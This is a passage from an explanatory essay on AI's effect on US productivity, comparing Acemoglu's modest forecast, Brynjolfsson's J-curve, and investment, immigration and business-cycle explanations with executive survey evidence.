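The best-known small forecast applies the same rule to every kind of work that AI can do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, started from estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the tasks in the US economy, and that using it would pay for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. Two experiments with writers and customer-service staff suggested average savings of 27 per cent in labour costs, which come to about 14.4 per cent of total costs once capital is included. The gain in total factor productivity is then

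0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 per cent because the experiments had tested easy tasks, in which everyone can agree on a good result, and AI should help less with harder ones.

The arithmetic in Acemoglu's forecast is sound, but its inputs are disputed. The estimate that AI would be cost-effective for 23 per cent of exposed tasks came from a study of computer vision, an older kind of AI that firms had to build specially for each use. If AI were instead cost-effective for 60 per cent of those tasks and halved their labour costs, the gain would rise to about 3.2 per cent over ten years, or 0.3 percentage points a year, a substantial addition to a growth rate of about 1 per cent. The forecast also leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, except for a rough allowance for new tasks, some of which Acemoglu expects to be harmful.

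The data do not yet show which of these versions is right. Acemoglu's central forecast is a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect. Modest national figures fit that forecast, but they are also consistent with a gain several times larger that other changes have hidden.

### The argument for a delayed gain

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has long argued that national statistics at first understate the productivity gains from a new technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson pointed out that firms have to redesign work and retrain people before they benefit from a technology, and that national accounts record this effort as a cost but leave out the asset it creates.

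A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce 200,000 dollars' worth of goods a year. In the first year, ten of them stop making goods and rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. Sales fall from 20 million to 18 million dollars, and measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. If the accounts counted the new procedures as an investment worth 2 million dollars, productivity would be unchanged. In the second year, all 100 workers make goods, the new procedures make them 15 per cent more productive, and sales reach 23 million dollars. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, almost twice the true gain, because the first year's figure was too low.

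In this account, national growth figures are wrong only while hidden investment is rising or falling as a share of output. If firms put 1 per cent of their output into reorganising every year, measured productivity is about 1 per cent too low, but its growth rate is right. A large AI gain in 2025 would be hidden only if firms had sharply increased this investment that year, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

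Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from AI have begun to appear in US productivity. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He relied on a large downward revision to the number of jobs and on strong forecasts of output. The official figure was 2.2 per cent, later revised to 2.3. Growth had therefore slowed from 2.9 per cent in 2024, and growth in total factor productivity slowed even more.

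The figures for 2026 fit his argument better. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes growth strengthening across the business economy after an unstable start to 2025, and the third quarter was exceptional. But growth over the year to September was below that of 2024. A J-curve is also hard to refute over a short period, because weak productivity can count as the initial dip and strong productivity as the later rise.

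### Investment, immigration and the business cycle

Sceptics have offered other explanations for the strong numbers, including investment in AI itself. Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody uses them productively. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) finds that AI accounts for almost all the growth in US investment, and business spending on information processing equipment grew at an annualised 37.4 per cent in the third quarter.

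AI investment adds less to GDP growth than it appears to, because much of the equipment is imported and GDP subtracts imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued early in 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025 for this reason. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026 the boost from computer and software investment was about the same size as the subtraction for imported computers and chips. This comparison leaves out the additional contributions from construction and from spending by people whose shares have risen.

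New equipment can also raise labour productivity by giving each worker more capital. In 2025 this accounted for 0.9 points of the 2.2 per cent growth in labour productivity that the Bureau reported that March, down from 1.1 points of 3.0 per cent the year before.

Stricter immigration enforcement could raise average output per hour by removing workers from low-paid industries such as farming and construction, even if nobody works any better. The Bureau estimates that changes in the workforce added 0.4 points in 2025 and 0.3 in 2024, so enforcement added at most about 0.1 points to growth. This estimate may be too low, because the Bureau sorts workers by age, education and sex, not birthplace, and averages the results over three years, which would blur a sudden change.

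The business cycle is probably the best alternative to AI as an explanation for a single strong quarter. When demand jumps, firms usually get more out of their existing staff before they hire, so output per hour rises and later falls back. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and that the economy lost jobs in November. She suggests that high productivity may instead explain the weak hiring. If demand holds up, later hiring can distinguish the two explanations, because firms that were only stretching their staff will have to add workers and firms that AI has made more productive will not.

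### Executives and organisations

Executives mostly report little effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In a PwC survey of chief executives published in January 2026, more than half said that AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs.

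Executives may not notice gains as large as those measured in the studies of developers. If 2 per cent of a company's staff write software and they become 20 per cent more productive, the company gains only 0.4 per cent. The surveys also took place around the end of 2025, when agents were only starting to become reliable. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about 0.5 per cent a year. That is some seven times Acemoglu's rate, but the executives were presumably thinking of output per worker, which rises with investment as well as efficiency.

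In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect a slow rise even if the models keep improving quickly. They regard AI as transformative, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which make up much of a business's work.

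Kapoor and colleagues agree with Brynjolfsson that reorganisation comes before the productivity gain. The evidence from software firms is consistent with this, since the firm that doubled its pull requests also changed how it reviewed code. However, Brynjolfsson's J-curve implies that national statistics miss progress firms have already made, while Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that much of the progress has yet to happen. Comparing firms that use the same tools would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the speed of reorganisation determines the speed of the gains, firms that have rebuilt their testing, approval and sales around AI should already be well ahead of those that have only bought subscriptions, and national productivity will rise as fast as other firms copy them.
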